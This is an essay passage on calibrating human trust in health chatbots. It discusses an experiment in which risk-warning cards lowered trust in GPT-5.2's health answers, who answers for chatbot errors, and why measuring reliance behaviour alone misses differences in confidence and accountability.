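Zhou and colleagues used their eleven statements in an experiment with 500 American adults. The only warning 116 of them saw was the line "AI can make mistakes" under some example conversations. The other 384 read cards about the risks of language models, each with a sample health conversation in which something went wrong. The cards covered either general risks or risks specific to health, and some people also read why the risks arise, for example because a model generates text from probabilities. Everyone then saw the same five replies from GPT-5.2, on pre-diabetes, low mood, loneliness, knee pain and healthy eating.

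Trust averaged 3.13 out of 5 among people who saw only the standard line and 2.73 among those who read the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health lowered trust more than general cards did. Explaining why the risks arise made no clear difference.

The researchers had expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot for health, which is a kind of self-confidence rather than confidence in an answer. This self-confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

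Zhou and colleagues conclude that such warnings can correct misplaced trust. They found that warnings lower trust scores, but they didn't compare the scores with how often a chatbot was right, so the study doesn't show whether the lower scores are more accurate. Scores fell on every part of the scale, including people's willingness to give their phone number. People who have just read a stack of cards about failures may also guess which answers the researchers expect, even without being told the study's aim.

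Higher self-confidence might not have been an improvement, either. Among people who saw only the standard line, those who did worst on a two-question test of AI knowledge trusted the models most and felt surest about when to use them. If they were too sure, the cards would have helped by making them less so. The cards raised self-confidence only among people who knew more about AI. This result came from one of ten exploratory tests of how the effects varied between people, and it was the only one (p = 0.001) that remained significant after a standard correction for running ten tests.

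The effect also depended on the task. The cards reduced people's preference for a language model over a search engine when they had medical questions or needed help living with a condition, but not when they wanted company. Companionship was the only task for which people preferred the model, with or without the cards. Someone who wants company has little reason to be put off by learning that the model gets facts wrong.

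Many participants wrote afterwards that people should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. Their comments suggest that the cards gave them a reason to check but no easy way to do it. The experiment didn't test whether they would accept fewer wrong answers.

### Telling people who is answerable

These warnings weren't designed to correct trust in the narrow sense, and the participants disagreed about responsibility. One blamed privacy risks on users who share too much, while another wrote that "no one has yet decided who is liable if the AI is wrong". Courts have begun to decide this, though not in the same way everywhere. A person can know how often a chatbot errs and still be wrong about whether anyone will be held responsible for the error.

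Being clear about who is responsible could also change how people rely on a chatbot. Everett and colleagues describe an experiment in which people felt less responsible for decisions in a simulated drone strike when an AI system had helped them. In simulated flights, people with AI recommendations missed more problems and took more wrong actions than people without them, perhaps because they felt less accountable. Reminding a nurse that she is responsible for any dose she passes on may therefore make her check more carefully. This is a guess, since neither experiment tested such a reminder and both tasks are rather different from hers.

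Telling a patient that the hospital answers for its chatbot might instead lead him to check the chatbot's answers less. That would be sensible if the hospital reviews the answers, but risky if it only promises to pay compensation. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which certification raised people's trust in an AI system before they used it but made them less vigilant. Certification resembles a statement of responsibility because in both cases someone vouches for the system, so a statement meant to correct misplaced trust could easily make misplaced reliance worse.

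### Does practice need all three?

A designer might object that she doesn't need all three concepts. She wants people to follow good advice and reject bad advice, and she can measure that directly. If they do both, she might see no reason to ask how sure they feel or whom they would blame. Raees and Papangelis come close to this view when they argue that ratings of trust and confidence don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

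She is right for some purposes. If she wants to compare two versions of a chatbot on questions with known answers, she can learn most of what she needs from people's choices, and a trust score would add little.

Suppose three hospitals each offer a chatbot, and patients at each follow 40% of its wrong answers. At the first hospital, patients think the chatbot is almost never wrong. At the second, they know its error rate but can't reach anyone who could check an answer. At the third, a leaflet has given them the false impression that a nurse reads every reply before they see it. A designer who measures only how often patients follow wrong answers can't tell these cases apart. Publishing the error rate would help at the first hospital but not at the second, where patients need a telephone line to a pharmacist. The third hospital has to correct the leaflet or employ a nurse to read the replies.

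Patients at the third hospital also have a complaint that patients at the others don't, because the hospital led them to count on a check that nobody carried out. Even those who received only correct answers can fairly complain about this, although the designer's measure would classify their reliance as a success.

Differences in confidence also matter, even when people rely on a chatbot equally. Suppose two sisters take turns caring for their father, and each gives him the dose that a chatbot recommends. One is sure the dose is right and the other thinks it probably is. If he feels dizzy the next morning, the first sister may look for another cause while the second rings the pharmacist. The second sister also has a duty that the first doesn't see, which is to mention her doubt when she hands over to a neighbour for the weekend. If she writes down the dose as certain, she misleads the neighbour,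 whereas her sister, who has no doubt to report, would at worst be passing on a mistake.

The designer's measure can even miss some problems with reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgement on one occasion, from overdependence, a pattern of letting the system replace one's own judgement and learning. A trainee who accepts a chatbot's good advice and rejects its bad advice would get a perfect score today, but if she stops working problems out for herself, she may be unable to spot the bad advice in two years.

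The designer could reasonably reply that she would look into the causes whenever the behaviour went wrong, but she would need more than an overall trust score to tell them apart. She could pick one answer that a patient had acted on and ask the patient how likely it was to be right, what they would have done without it, what they had checked, and who, if anyone, would have let them down if it had been wrong. Patients at the first hospital would probably give very high odds. Those at the second would give lower odds and explain that they had no way to check, and only those at the third would mention the nurse.
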